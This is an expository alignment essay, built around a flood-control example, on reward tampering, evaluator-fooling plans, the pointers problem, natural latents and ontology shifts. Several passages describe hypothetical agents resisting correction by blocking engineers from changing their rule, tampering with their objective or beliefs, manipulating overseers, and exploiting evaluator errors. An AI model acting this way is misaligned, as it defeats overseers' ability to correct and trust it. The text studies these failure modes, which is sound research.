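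The second sum doesn't specify what the agent assumes about its own later choices. In a version of the grid world with diamonds, the scoring rule starts out wrong and rewards rocks. The agent can correct the rule by visiting a square that represents the user, or change it by stepping on squares that hold the rule's settings. An ordinary reward maximiser changes the settings so that both rocks and diamonds earn reward, and collects both. An agent that uses its current rule and foresees that a corrected rule would change its later behaviour avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. An agent that uses its current rule but plans as if it would keep that rule forever neither avoids the user nor touches the settings, so it gets corrected along the way and then collects diamonds, as intended.

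The dam service might begin with a rule that counts garden sheds as homes, which the engineers plan to correct next week. A service that judges schedules by the count it will later record would set that count to zero. One that judges them by its present rule and foresees the correction would have a reason to prefer schedules that flood the road to the control room, since this could keep the engineers from changing the rule. One that uses its present rule but ignores the correction would propose schedules that save sheds for a week and schedules that save homes afterwards. Applying the present objective therefore stops a planner from cheating on that objective, but it can also make the planner defend a mistaken one. Ignoring future changes to the rule avoids this, but also gives the service no reason to protect a good rule from accidental damage.

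One assumption behind these results is that the rule is private, meaning it affects the world only through the agent's choices. If the mayor read the rule and ordered evacuations only when it seemed strict enough, the service could have a reason to change the rule to bring about evacuations. Another assumption is that the score depends only on the state of the world, not on the rule itself. An objective such as "the number of homes this program lists as flooded" would break that assumption, and changing the list would then count as success by the service's current standard.

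The same choice arises for beliefs. Let $b'$ be the belief state the service will have after the storm, so that $b'(s)$ is the probability it will then give to state $s$, and let $s'$ be the state that actually follows. A designer could have the service maximise either of these:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_s b'(s)\,U(s)\Big] \qquad\text{or}\qquad \mathbb{E}\big[U(s')\big]$$

An objective over the internal world model scores a plan by the utility the service expects to believe it has achieved, while an objective over the actual world scores it by the utility the service expects to achieve. The two scores are equal if the service will update its beliefs by Bayes' rule from a correct model. In the 200-home district, for example, both give 40 expected flooded homes.

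The service could also overwrite the district's entry with "dry, certain". Its future belief would then put the number of flooded homes at zero, but its present model still predicts 40. A service that judges plans by its future belief makes the edit, while one that judges them by its present model gains nothing from it. If the second service still has decisions to make, the edit would lead it to ignore the gauge and never divert water, so its present model predicts the loss of the 23 homes that the gauge could save. After the last decision of the night, the edit does no harm and the service is indifferent to it.

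Agents that learn their objective face a version of this problem too. Dewey's value learners start with several candidate utility functions and weight each by its probability given the evidence. The service might be unsure whether the engineers care about 40 holiday cottages that stand empty in winter. The post *value learners and wireheading* reports Dewey's point that such an agent can't deliberately raise the probability of a convenient candidate, provided the probabilities are well behaved. According to the post, this helps only if the designers trust the overall utility function. If they instead specify a starting function and rules for updating it, the system can drift in surprising directions, including something like wireheading. If one rule told the service to adopt any objective sent from the chief engineer's account, a service that scored plans by its later objective would value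 access to that account.

Everitt and colleagues reach a similar result for agents that learn the intended objective directly. Under assumptions like those above, such an agent's only reason to influence the user's data is to make it more informative. This is usually welcome, but it could include forcing answers out of people. For example, a service unsure about the cottages might ring the engineers all night. The designer must also specify how the data relates to what the user wants, because the agent never observes the intended objective. Designers often assume that users act roughly rationally towards their goals, but this assumption fits poorly when the agent has tampered with a message.

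### Plans that fool the evaluator

In 2022 Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, raised an objection that still applies after all of these repairs. He considered designs in which one part of a system proposes plans and another part, the evaluator, grades them. He argued that if the first part aims at high grades, it is looking for any plan that gets one, including plans that the evaluator grades highly by mistake. This can happen even when the grade can't be tampered with. For example, if the grade were the rating Albert Einstein would give after long thought, nobody could alter it, but there could still be plans that would fool him.

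The dam's evaluator might estimate flooding from the amount of water released on each calendar day. A heavy release centred on midnight would then count as two moderate ones, and the evaluator would predict 4 flooded homes when 45 would actually flood. The engineers' evaluator is unchanged and the service applies the current version, so neither the table of proposals nor Everitt and colleagues' diagrams would show a problem. If the service's objective is to get good evaluations, the midnight release is an excellent plan.

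Turner illustrated the alternative with a mother who wants her child to work hard at school. She could make the child care about doing what she would evaluate as hard work, or make the child care about working hard. Only the first child has a reason to look for ways to fool her, or his mental model of her. Turner imagines the second child noticing that a conversation about video games will distract him in class, and walking away from it. This child also makes predictions and compares plans, but he isn't trying to find a plan that gets a high grade. Turner was about 95% confident that nobody will train an evaluator secure against a planner as intelligent as itself, and about 90% confident that this holds even if the evaluator is somewhat smarter. He recommended against aiming systems at evaluations and against searching every possible plan for the one with the highest score.

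One critic agreed that the danger is real but doubted that the alternative escapes it, because the value someone instils can also be slightly wrong. The mother might end up with a child who values difficult challenges, enrols in harder and harder courses and gets worse and worse grades. The critic also argued that an evaluator can have errors, as long as the planner can't exploit them. Considering only two or three plans doesn't guarantee safety, the critic added, because something must have selected those plans. A defender of Turner's view replied that designs aimed at evaluations have two problems, because the designer may end up with the wrong evaluator and the planner then works against it. The critic thought this depended on the size of each error, since one large error can be worse than two small ones.

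Turner answered that values need not be exact, because a planner uses its values to steer its search and doesn't search for ways to exploit them. This is persuasive for small errors in the values. Someone who loves his mother a little less than perfectly doesn't look for the strangest thing that would count as loving her. It is less persuasive for errors like valuing pictures of diamonds instead of diamonds, which is the kind the critic raised. Another commenter defended the use of an evaluator in planning on practical grounds, arguing that a system that can neither imitate existing behaviour nor practise extensively has to plan with a model and a learned estimate of what is good.

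Part of the dispute was whether such a planner works against itself. Turner held that a sensible agent would avoid searching for inputs that fool its own evaluator. The critic replied that an agent can regard its evaluator as mistaken only if it has another standard to judge the evaluator by. AIXI, for example, would gain nothing by its own standard if it stopped pursuing reward, and the defender conceded this for agents of that kind.

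The dam service could be either kind. If it has only the day-by-day evaluator, nothing in the program can identify the midnight release as an error, and the service will return it whenever the search finds it. A search can similarly find errors in a learned model without aiming at them. If the service also has an hourly model of the river, which predicts 45 flooded homes and shows why the evaluator misses them, the engineers could let it propose a repair to the evaluator before the next storm. A service that scores plans by the flooded homes in the hourly model would score the repair as an improvement, because it would lead to better schedules. The repair would count as a loss if the service scored plans by the grades it expects, since the midnight release would no longer get a 4.

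## What the model's variables refer to

The hourly model can expose the evaluator's mistake only if its entries for homes refer to the places where people live. Suppose the model's builders took the homes from an old land register that omits a caravan park where 40 families now live all year and still lists 12 cottages that the town pulled down long ago.

The river will overflow somewhere in the next storm. Sending the water through the caravan park floods no registered homes and scores 0, while sending it over the empty plots floods 12 registered homes and scores −12. The service proposes the caravan park, although nobody has tampered with anything and the forecast of the water is right. Whether it has made a mistake about homes or correctly counted something else depends on the referent of the variable "flooded homes", meaning what the variable stands for.

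### The pointers problem

Wentworth (2020) named and stated the general difficulty in *The Pointers Problem*. He asked which functions of which variables in the environment, or in another world model, correspond to the latent variables in an agent's model, if any do, what "correspond" means here, and how a designer could turn that correspondence into an objective for an AI. In programming, a pointer is a value that gives the location of another value. People experience their latent variables as pointers, because someone who thinks about a tree takes herself to be thinking about something in the garden.

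Wentworth works the problem out for a simplified person, an agent that maximises expected utility by the textbook rules. Its world model is a causal graph, a network of variables with arrows from causes to effects. The agent chooses the action $a$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[u(X)\mid do(A=a)]$$

$X$ stands for all the variables in the model and $u$ is the utility function. The notation $do(A=a)$ means that the agent sets its action to $a$, so the formula counts only what the action causes. Most of the variables in $X$ are latent. People care about trees, cars and other people, for example, but they infer these from the light that reaches their eyes. Even a perfect Bayesian reasoner could not work out the position of every atom in a tree from a video feed.

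The model also contains more variables than the agent ever calculates. Wentworth borrows the idea of lazy evaluation from programming, where a program can store a rule for producing an endless list and compute an entry only when it is needed. Utility can work the same way. If $u$ is a sum of terms $f(X_i)$, one for each of a million people, and a decision affects only the third person, the agent needs to compare only $f(X_3)$ under each option. An engineer's utility function can therefore depend on every household in the country, and she can still choose between two schedules that affect only one town without estimating the variables for households elsewhere.

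Wentworth holds two views about his own values that he finds hard to reconcile. He wants other people to be happy, not just to look happy to him. In a later note on the post, he imagines paying someone to engrave his name on a plaque and launch it out of the solar system. If the engraver left the name off, Wentworth would never find out, but he still wouldn't have got what he wanted. So the inputs to his utility function seem to be actual states of the world. But people had values before anyone had heard of quantum fields, so the inputs can't be complete physical descriptions. They are things like people and trees, which enter the calculation as variables in a model, and the model may be wrong about what exists. Wentworth says that talking about his values actually being satisfied is a "type error", the programmer's term for giving a function the wrong kind of input.

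His example is a person who values the happiness of ghosts. This person wants real ghosts to be happy, but ghosts don't exist. An AI that plans with the person's model will predict the world badly. An AI that plans with a better model will have no variable for ghosts' happiness, so it can't evaluate the person's utility function.

Demski (2021), in *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, changed the example to answer the obvious reply that if there are no ghosts, then no ghost is unhappy and the AI has nothing to do. In the new version, the members of a society explain honesty, diligence and not killing relatives by the need to keep their ancestors' ghosts happy. On learning that there are no ghosts, they might keep the rules and drop the explanation, drop every rule that the explanation supported, or try to work out which rules they would have come to value anyway. Demski argues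 that they would not trust their first reaction, so an AI could not serve them just by predicting that reaction and acting on it. The 12 demolished cottages are a milder case of the same problem. The model has variables for them and the score depends on those variables, but nothing in the valley corresponds to them. In this case, though, everyone agrees that the cottages should be removed from the model.

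One reviewer of Wentworth's post proposed a precise meaning for "correspond". The scheme starts with a coarse model that contains the things a person cares about. It admits a more detailed model only if that model comes with a map from its states to the coarse states and behaves as the coarse model allows. The utility of a detailed state is the utility of the coarse state it maps to. In the dam example, the coarse model could list each home as wet or dry, and a model that tracks water room by room would map any home with a wet room to "wet". Because the coarse model never changes, the designers have to decide what counts as a home before any learning starts.

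### Why good predictions do not settle what a variable stands for

Improving the model may not fix a bad proposal. Suppose the engineers add gauges and a finer terrain map until the service can forecast the depth of water on every square metre of the valley. It now correctly predicts that the caravan park will be a metre under water, but it still counts no flooded homes there because it counts only homes on the register. If the alarm system also takes its list of households from the register, the service will predict every flood report correctly too, and nothing it observes will ever conflict with its model.

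All the evidence fits two descriptions of this service. The variable may stand for homes, in which case the model is wrong about 52 of them, or for entries in the register, in which case it is right about all of them. Wentworth raises the same difficulty when he asks how good a person's world model is. People usually measure a model's accuracy by how well it predicts what they observe, but the accuracy that matters for values is how well it estimates the latent variables. It isn't clear what that means when a latent variable may correspond to nothing. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) traces the general problem to the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, who popularised the point that models with radically different internal structures can make exactly the same testable predictions.

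Some statisticians conclude that latent variables refer to nothing beyond the data. *Cognitive Constructivism and the Epistemic Significance of Sharp Statistical Hypotheses* (2010) quotes a 1984 warning from Brian Everitt (not the Everitt who works on reward tampering). He criticised investigators who name the factors in their statistical models and then treat those factors as real. For him, saying that verbal ability is whatever certain tests have in common is only shorthand for the correlations between the tests. If "flooded homes" were likewise shorthand for patterns in the readings, a model-internal objective would in effect be an observation-based one. But the dam's model does more than summarise readings, since it can predict floods that nobody reports. Everitt allows that a scientist may assume that a latent variable is equivalent to something in her theory. The pointers problem is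 to say what would make that assumption true.

Philosophers of mind ask what makes an internal state about one thing and not another. According to causal theories, a state is about whatever reliably causes it. Water on a registered plot causes the count to rise, so on this view the count is about registered plots and the service has made no mistake. The standard objection is that such theories make it hard to explain how a state could be wrong. If mud on a gauge also raises the count, the count would seem to be about "flood or mud", and mud could never make it wrong. Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem. According to teleological theories, such as Ruth Millikan's, a state is about whatever it has the function of tracking, and that function comes from design or natural selection. The engineers installed the count to track homes, so on this view a count that omits the caravan park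 doesn't perform its function.

The teleological answer matches the engineers' complaint better, but it is less useful for a variable that nobody designed. A learned variable gets its function from its training, and training that rewarded correct predictions about registered homes would fit a variable for register entries as well as one for homes. The service proposes the caravan park whichever theory is right.

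### Demski's five problems and the depression example

Demski wrote his follow-up because people discussing Wentworth's post had different problems in mind. He separated five of them, against the background of Goodhart's law, here the claim that a planner which pushes hard on an approximate objective will usually produce bad results. The dam examples are additions to his list:

| Problem | Source of the difficulty | Example at the dam |
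|---|---|---|
| Amplified values | People cannot evaluate options well enough for their judgement to be the target | The engineers approve a schedule because they cannot picture every street |
| Compressed pointer | Designers must indicate human values with little information | The instructions are "protect homes", and the service must learn the rest |
| Identifiability | Many combinations of values and beliefs explain the same behaviour | The engineers' record fits people who want few floods and choose well, and people who want many floods and choose badly |
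| Ontology mismatch | The values use variables that the AI's model lacks | The service tracks water by map square and has no variable for homes |
| Wireheading and manipulation | A system that is unsure of people's values may gain by changing them | The service persuades the engineers that wet ground floors do not matter |

Wentworth's opening example belongs mainly to the first row. An AI shows a person pictures of possible worlds and asks her to rank them. Some of the worlds have a genocide under way, but it is visible only in pictures that include a news broadcast about it. She ranks those pictures low, and the AI concludes that she objects to the coverage. Wentworth considers having her rank the AI's actions instead, but she can't foresee all their effects, and some actions may not fit into her model. A premodern thinker, for instance, could hardly have judged a proposal for genetic engineering.

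Preferring simple explanations doesn't solve the problem in the third row, because Stuart Armstrong, another alignment researcher, showed that an AI with this preference can still infer the exact reverse of a person's values. Wentworth adds that a person's choices give no evidence of how much she values the happiness of people those choices never affect.

Demski takes the fourth row to be Wentworth's main subject, and uses depression as an example. People talk about depression as one hidden condition that produces poor sleep, low mood and other symptoms. Many psychologists believe that it is a set of phenomena that reinforce each other, with no underlying condition. A model without a hidden variable needs a link between every pair of symptoms, which means 10 links for five symptoms and 435 for thirty. Adding a hidden variable reduces this to one link per symptom, so a mind with limited memory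 has good reason to adopt one, even if nothing in the world corresponds to it. But once a person uses the variable, she treats it as an extra fact that could in principle vary while the symptoms stay the same, and she may come to care about that fact.

Suppose people want to eliminate depression but cannot hold the full network of symptoms in their minds. An AI understands the network in detail but has no variable for depression. It could try to convince people that their depression is gone, which would influence a variable in their model that its own model lacks. It could also plan with the people's cruder model, but it would then treat them less effectively than it knows how to. Wentworth suggests translating between the two models as faithfully as possible. Demski objects that there may be no good translation, in which case the system should recognise the failure and not act on the least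 bad one.

His own proposal starts from the people who want help. They can have beliefs about whether the AI's estimates follow the true state of the thing they care about, even if they could not produce those estimates themselves. He compares the AI to a psychiatrist who also has a doctorate in research psychology and a Nobel prize for a theory of depression that has led to better treatments. Most people would trust her judgement of how depressed someone is more than their own. So an AI should pursue people's values using models whose estimates, in those people's judgement, correlate with the true state of what they care about. If the target were instead agreement between the AI's estimates and people's own, the AI could reach it by fooling them.

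Under this proposal, the engineers at the dam could drive around the valley with the service's list of homes and check whether people live at the listed addresses, without understanding the service's model. They would quickly find the empty plots and would probably notice the caravans. But the proposal relies on the engineers' beliefs about what tracking looks like. If they checked the list against the land register instead, they would find perfect agreement and trust the service completely.

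### Learning the objective from labelled examples

Designers could teach a variable by example instead of checking it afterwards. In *Stable Pointers to Value II*, Demski describes an approach he calls model-utility learning. The system learns a model of the world only to predict well and, alongside it, trains a separate classifier to recognise success. The classifier's input is the state of the model, not the observations. In his example, a system sees many cases of people building bridges and not building them, infers what is physically going on in each, and learns which physical situations count as building a bridge.

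A classifier that works on camera images could mistake a video of bridge-building for the real thing. A classifier that works on the physical situations in the model can reject even a trick that nobody anticipated, because no one is building a bridge in the modeled situation. If the model changes, the designers can retrain the classifier on the same examples.

Demski objects that the examples also fit another concept. People chose and labelled them, so "the situations that people labelled as bridge-building for this system" will always fit at least as well as "building a bridge", and may fit better because people make mistakes. Suppose an inspector labels 1,000 homes after past storms as flooded or dry, and gets three wrong. The concept "water came indoors", allowing for one mistake in a hundred, gives the labels a probability of about $2^{-34}$. The concept "the inspector marked it as flooded"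 gives them a probability of 1. If each extra bit in the description of a concept halves its prior probability, as in Hibbard's scheme, the wrong concept ends up more probable unless its description is over 34 bits longer, which is about four typed characters.

More examples of failure cannot separate the two concepts. That would require a home that the inspector marked as flooded but labeled "dry", which is impossible because her mark is the label.

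A service with the wrong concept of "flooded" could fail in different ways. If the concept covers only homes that the inspector marked in the training data, no home can flood in a future storm, and all schedules score the same. If it covers whatever an inspector marks in the future, the best schedule is one that washes out the inspector's road, so that the inspector can't reach the homes to mark them. A commenter on Demski's post described a more active failure, in which the AI learns the category of things that cause people to include them as examples, and then creates stimuli that would have that effect on anyone who saw them.

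Demski next proposes letting people judge the candidate concepts as well as the examples. The system could ask the engineers to classify invented cases, including cases in worlds where nobody labels anything. For example, it could ask whether houses are flooded if water fills them in a valley that no inspector has ever visited. The engineers would say yes, which would rule out the concept that depends on inspectors. For this to work in general, the system has to explain the contents of its learned model in terms people can understand, which Demski regards as a large problem of its own. The engineers would also have to come across the right question, because a case about an unvisited valley doesn't test how a concept treats caravans.

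### Natural latents

Wentworth thinks the problem has a solution for at least some variables. Trees, for example, are a pattern that recurs in many places on Earth, and examining one tree gives information about others. An alien with a very different model could notice this too. The natural abstraction hypothesis is the more general claim that many kinds of mind will arrive at the same high-level concepts because of how the world is arranged.

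Wentworth and Lorell have proved a result about when this must happen. Two agents, Alice and Bob, have models that make the same predictions about two parts of the world, $X_1$ and $X_2$, but may use entirely different latent variables to do so. Alice's variable $\Lambda$ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions. The mediation condition requires $\Lambda$ to account for everything that the two parts have in common, so that once $\Lambda$ is known, neither part carries further information about the other:

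$$P[X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda] = P[X_1 \mid \Lambda]\,P[X_2 \mid \Lambda]$$

The redundancy condition requires that either part alone be enough to determine $\Lambda$, up to a small error $\epsilon$:

$$H(\Lambda \mid X_1) \le \epsilon \qquad\text{and}\qquad H(\Lambda \mid X_2) \le \epsilon$$

$H(\Lambda \mid X_1)$ is the uncertainty about $\Lambda$, in bits, that remains after seeing $X_1$. The standard example of a natural latent comes from a gas that has settled to an even temperature. Any sizeable chunk of the gas gives nearly the same estimate of the temperature, and distant chunks have nothing else in common, so the temperature is a natural latent between them. An earlier post, *Natural Latents: The Concepts*, gives the general properties of dogs as a latent between individual dogs.

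Suppose Bob can use any variable that satisfies the mediation condition. By the theorem, Alice can guarantee that her variable is a function of his if and only if hers is a natural latent. If both parts determine $\Lambda$, then $\Lambda$ is information that they share. All shared information passes through Bob's variable, so his variable determines $\Lambda$. Conversely, Bob could use $X_1$ or $X_2$ itself as his variable, so Alice's guarantee holds only if each part alone determines her variable.

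The result still holds approximately when there are small errors. If redundancy holds to within $\epsilon$ and mediation is exact, Bob's variable leaves at most $2\epsilon$ bits of uncertainty about Alice's. The district of 200 homes has a 20% chance of flooding, so the uncertainty about whether it floods is 0.72 bits. With one gauge at each end, right nine times in ten, either gauge alone would leave 0.36 bits. The theorem's bound would then be 0.73 bits, which is more than the total uncertainty, so it guarantees nothing. With five such gauges at each end and independent errors, the gauges at either end would leave 0.034 bits, and the bound would be only 0.07. In that case, any model that fully explained the agreement between the two ends would have to contain almost all the information about whether the district had flooded, however strange its other variables were.

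That answers part of the pointers problem, but it covers floods much better than homes. A flood leaves traces all over a district. A caravan, a flat and a houseboat are homes because people live in them, and the gauges carry no information about that. A reader of *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) has the same worry about chairs. Rocking chairs, stools and airplane seats have little in common physically except that one person can sit on them, which may not unify them in the way that dogs or gases are unified. According to the post, the examples in work on natural latents are repeatedly gases, dogs, coins and trees, and very rarely friendship, loyalty or goodness. The post proposes a fixed list of test cases, from balls and oranges to monogamy and consciousness.

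The redundancy condition is also hard to reconcile with Wentworth's account of values. He cares about what goes on inside things that look alike, such as whether a smiling face is really a grimace. If the evidence doesn't settle that question, no part of the evidence does either, so the answer is not a natural latent over that evidence.

Wentworth and Lorell say that the theorem guarantees a translation in principle but leaves the agents to find out which words go with which variables. Bob's variable might determine Alice's through a function that nobody could find or compute in practice. This matters for Wentworth's plan, described in his end-of-year update, *The Plan* (2025), to look through an AI's internal concepts for a good target and redirect the AI's search towards it. He calls natural latents a major foothold, but notes that the theory specifies what information a good model has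 to carry and specifies much less about how the model will represent it. He describes the study of how trained networks store such patterns as wide open. A commenter doubts that the plan can work for concepts like love and humour, which may depend on having a human kind of mind.

The mathematics is also still changing. Some variables satisfy a looser version of the conditions, in which the observed parts need not determine the variable. A commenter's example is the temperature of a bathroom, which affects both whether the mirror fogs and whether a person has goose pimples. Neither sign gives the exact temperature, but if both change at about the same temperature, you can tell from either one whether the room is above or below that point. Whether it is above or below is a variable of the strict kind. Wentworth's group conjectured that whenever a variable of the loose kind exists, one of the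 strict kind exists too, to a comparable approximation. *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* presented a proof in 2025, but one step was invalid and the group could not repair it. They announced a new proof in August 2026. The translation theorem does not depend on the conjecture, because it assumes a variable of the strict kind.

### Whether language already locates the variables

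A commenter on Wentworth's post thought the problem might largely solve itself, because a very capable AI will understand what people mean by their words, and probably what they would mean if they were better informed. People could then pick out the variables in the AI's model by describing what they want in English. Later commenters pointed to language models as evidence. A language model connected to a robot can pass the butter when asked, without needing a mathematical account of reference.

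Ordinary language supports the hopeful view that a model's variables can match concepts people use. Wentworth and Lorell observe that babies learn a word from a handful of examples, so they must have done nearly all the work of picking out possible referents before hearing it. Neural networks also appear to contain many concepts that people can recognise.

Wentworth replied that an AI can know what someone means without acting on it. Suppose training has made an AI maximise how often a person presses a button, and the person promises to press it in return for a design for a fusion power generator. The AI may understand the request perfectly and still hand over a design with side effects that she won't notice until she has pressed the button. The commenter answered that getting an agent to care about a variable is a different problem from finding the variable. Wentworth objected to separating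 the problems this way. He argued that even if the right variable exists somewhere in the AI, the designers have to know which one it is before they can build a training signal on it.

Another participant doubted that the words would refer to the right variable. The AI's concept of a fusion generator might cover whatever produces fusion most efficiently, while the person's concept includes safety features that she never thought to mention.

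Suppose the dam service's engineers add a language model and ask it whether a caravan where a family lives all year is a home. It would very likely answer yes, and it could probably explain why the empty plots are not homes. But the planner's score is still calculated from the register, so the answer has no effect until someone connects the two. If the engineers made the language model's verdicts the score, the planner would search for schedules that the model rates as flooding the fewest homes, including any it rates well by mistake, which is the danger Turner described with evaluators. The engineers could instead ask the language model what the register is likely to have missed, send someone to look, and correct the list of homes before the next storm.

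## What happens to the objective when the model is revised

Correcting the register changes which homes the service counts, but its model still has a variable for whether each home is dry or flooded. Other improvements remove those variables. Suppose the engineers install a new river model that divides the valley into grid cells and predicts the depth of water in each. It forecasts floods much better than the old model, but it has no variable for a home. The objective was minus the number of flooded homes, which the service can no longer calculate.

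A model's ontology is the set of things and variables that exist according to the model. An ordinary update changes only their values or probabilities, for example by raising the chance of a blocked culvert from 1% to 3%. A change of ontology replaces some of the things or variables themselves, as when a model goes from homes to cells.

Arbital's *ontology identification* gives the example of an agent that should make as much diamond as possible, where diamond means carbon atoms that each bond to four others. Its designers know about atoms but not about nuclei. Once the agent learns nuclear physics, its model no longer contains carbon atoms as basic objects, and something has to determine whether a nucleus with six protons counts as a carbon atom. The article calls this the utility rebinding problem. According to the article, an agent would probably face this problem long before it discovered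 new physics, because switching to a more efficient representation of diamonds would be enough to cause it.

An agent that scores its observations avoids this problem, because the possible observations stay the same whatever model predicts them. A service that counted flood reports could change models every week without redefining its objective. Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, notes that AIXI avoids the problem in this way, but he finds the solution unsatisfactory because a reward signal is only a proxy for the changes designers want in the environment. He therefore looks for a systematic way to translate a utility function from one model to another.

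### De Blanc's method

The method applies to models with a finite number of hidden states. At each time step the agent acts, the model moves to a new state, and that state produces a sensor reading. The matrix $T^x$ holds the probabilities of moving from one state to another under action $x$, and the matrix $A$ holds the probability of each reading in each state. The subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one.

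De Blanc looks for a map $\varphi$ that gives each new state a probability distribution over the old states. He requires the map to depend only on the structure of the two models, so the names of the states make no difference. Models with the same structure should match state for state, and models with nearly the same structure should nearly do so. To find such a map, he searches at the same time for a map $\psi$ in the opposite direction, and chooses the pair that minimises

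$$\sum_x D(T_1^x \,\|\, \psi T_0^x \varphi) + D(A_1 \,\|\, A_0\varphi) + \sum_x D(T_0^x \,\|\, \varphi T_1^x \psi) + D(A_0 \,\|\, A_1\psi)$$

$D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one probability distribution predicts outcomes that follow another. It is zero only when the two are the same, and for matrices de Blanc adds up the divergences of the columns. The product $\psi T_0^x \varphi$ translates a new state into old ones, predicts the effect of action $x$ with the old model, and translates the result back. It should agree with the new model's own prediction, $T_1^x$. The product $A_0\varphi$ gives the readings that the old model predicts for the translated state, and the last two terms make the same comparisons in the opposite direction. (The formula printed in the paper has an extra map in each of the two terms for readings. The version here follows the paper's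 text, because the printed matrices do not fit together.)

As an algorithm, the method runs as follows:

1. Write both models as matrices, and fill $\varphi$ and $\psi$ with random probabilities.
2. Calculate the mismatch with the formula.
3. Make small changes to the maps that lower the mismatch, until no small change helps.
4. Start again from other random maps, and keep the pair with the lowest mismatch.
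5. Give each new state the average utility of the old states to which $\varphi$ assigns it, weighted by the probabilities in $\varphi$.

De Blanc tried this on an agent whose goal is to stand at the right end of a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four squares, then learns that it has five. Its sensors show only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. The search stopped at several different maps, and de Blanc reports the best of ten runs. That map matches each end with the corresponding old end and divides the middle square about evenly between the two old inner squares. The new utility is 1 at the right end and 0 elsewhere, which is what most people would expect. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says that it would take too much computation for large models. *ontology identification* says that there are no candidate formulas for rebinding, which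 seems too harsh on de Blanc's method.

### From homes to grid cells

To apply the method at the dam, take a single home. In the old model it ends each storm either dry, with a utility of 0, or flooded, with a utility of −1. The new model gives the depth of water in the home's cell as 0, 10 or 60 centimetres. To keep the sums short, assume that the valley drains between storms, so each result depends only on the schedule, and that no gauge or text message reports on this home. The terms for readings are then zero whatever the maps are, and $\psi$ has no effect on the choice of $\varphi$. The best $\varphi$ is the one that comes closest to turning the new depth forecasts into the old flood forecasts:

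| Schedule | 0 cm | 10 cm | 60 cm | Chance of flooding in the old model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the reservoir days ahead | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Release early | 40% | 40% | 20% | 30% |
| Release late | 50% | 20% | 30% | 35% |

Let $a$ and $b$ be the probabilities with which $\varphi$ assigns 10 cm and 60 cm to "flooded". The top row makes 0 cm count as dry. The other rows require

$$0.4a + 0.2b = 0.30 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.2a + 0.3b = 0.35$$

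The solution is $a = 0.25$ and $b = 1$. Under the new objective, 60 cm of water has a utility of −1 and 10 cm has a utility of −0.25.

That result comes entirely from the old forecasts, even though it looks sensible. If the old model had predicted 20% and 30%, the same equations would have rated 10 cm of water as harmless. If it had predicted 60% and 50%, they would have rated 10 cm as bad as 60 cm. The engineers replaced the old model because it forecast badly, but the method still uses its forecasts to set how much ankle-deep water matters.

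The translation also cancels the benefit of the new model. The early release still scores 0.4 × (−0.25) + 0.2 × (−1) = −0.30 and the late one still scores −0.35, so the better forecasts change no decision. A gauge at the door would help, because the map would also have to fit its readings.

How bad 10 cm of water is depends on what people care about, and the structure of two models may not settle the question. *ontology identification* gives the example of carbon-14, which forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons. An agent that knows about neutrons needs a decision on whether carbon-14 counts towards diamond. The article compares this to asking how much people should care about chimpanzees, which have some but not all of the parts that make up a human mind.

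In the next case, several maps fit equally well. Suppose the home's street runs through two cells, north and south, and a storm either leaves both dry or puts just one under 60 cm of water. Each cell has a 10% chance of flooding after an early release and a 20% chance after a late one. The old model gives the home these same chances of flooding.

A map that counts water in the north cell as a flooded home reproduces the old forecasts exactly. So does a map that counts water in the south cell, or any mixture of the two, such as counting each as half a flood. The search returns whichever map it finds first.

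While the service has only these two schedules, the choice makes no difference to their scores. Then the engineers repair an old sluice, which makes possible a schedule with a 30% chance of flooding the north cell and no chance of flooding the south:

| Map | Release early | Release late | Use the sluice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home floods with the north cell | −0.10 | −0.20 | −0.30 |
| Home floods with the south cell | −0.10 | −0.20 | 0 |
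| Each cell counts as half a flood | −0.10 | −0.20 | −0.15 |

A service with the south map recommends the sluice. If the home stands in the north cell, it will flood in about three storms out of ten, and the service will score each of those floods as a success. The old model can't break the tie, because it has no forecast for the sluice. De Blanc assumes the agent's possible actions stay the same and leaves new ones to later work. A street map would show which cell the home is in, but the method ignores what the states are called.

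### Other things to hold fixed

*Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016), a thesis from the University of Tartu, describes ontology identification as connecting a system's goals to different ontologies so that changing the ontology doesn't change the goal's effect. It argues that this is many problems of varying difficulty, and that one large group of them involves changes in the level of detail.

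At the dam, keeping the effect the same can't mean recommending the same schedules, since the engineers bought the new model to get better ones. The new objective has to favour dry homes as the old one did. To bring that about, a designer has to carry something over from the old objective, and proposals differ in what they carry over:

| Rule | What stays fixed | What changes with the model |
|---|---|---|
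| De Blanc's map | The old utilities and the old model's predictions | The map from new states to old |
| Hibbard's rebinding | A specification and a matching procedure | The part of the model that the specification picks out |
| Relearning the classifier | The labelled examples | The classifier |
| Kosoy's ontological model | A coarse model and its utilities | The detail beneath the coarse model |

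Hibbard's agent would match its specification, "homes in the valley with water indoors", to the new model. He thinks people do much the same, binding their motives to structures in their models, such as the one that represents their mother, while they keep learning. This would deal with the two cells, because the specification can include the home's address.

It does less well with depth, because a specification can fit more than one variable, as Hibbard admits. The grid model has no "indoors", so the phrase could match any depth above the ground, above the doorstep or above the floorboards. Each match gives the service a different objective under the same wording, so whether its preference stays the same depends on the matching procedure.

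Model-utility learning, from Demski's *Stable Pointers to Value II*, relearns the classifier on the original examples. Demski says this can handle a change of ontology without new labels.

At the dam, records of past storms would probably show that the inspector marked the home as flooded when the north cell was under water. They would show what depth counts as flooded only if she visited homes with shallow water. If she saw only dry homes and homes with 60 cm of water, classifiers with thresholds of 5 cm and 50 cm would both label every example correctly. The old model did not represent depth, so this ambiguity could not arise. A more detailed model therefore gives a classifier more ways to fit the examples but mislabel the next storm. One commenter on Demski's post asked whether a system that learned to play the piano in a green room might take the green room to be part of the task. The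 relearned objective agrees with the old one about past storms, but is not guaranteed to agree about other cases.

Vanessa Kosoy, who reviewed Wentworth's post, proposed starting from a coarse model of what people care about, which she calls the ontological model, and admitting only hypotheses that map onto it. The ontological model can leave its probabilities open, for example by allowing any schedule to flood the home between 0% and 50% of the time, so hypotheses with quite different forecasts can fit it. Utilities carry over through the map, as in de Blanc's method, but each hypothesis comes with its map, so nobody has to search for one after the revision.

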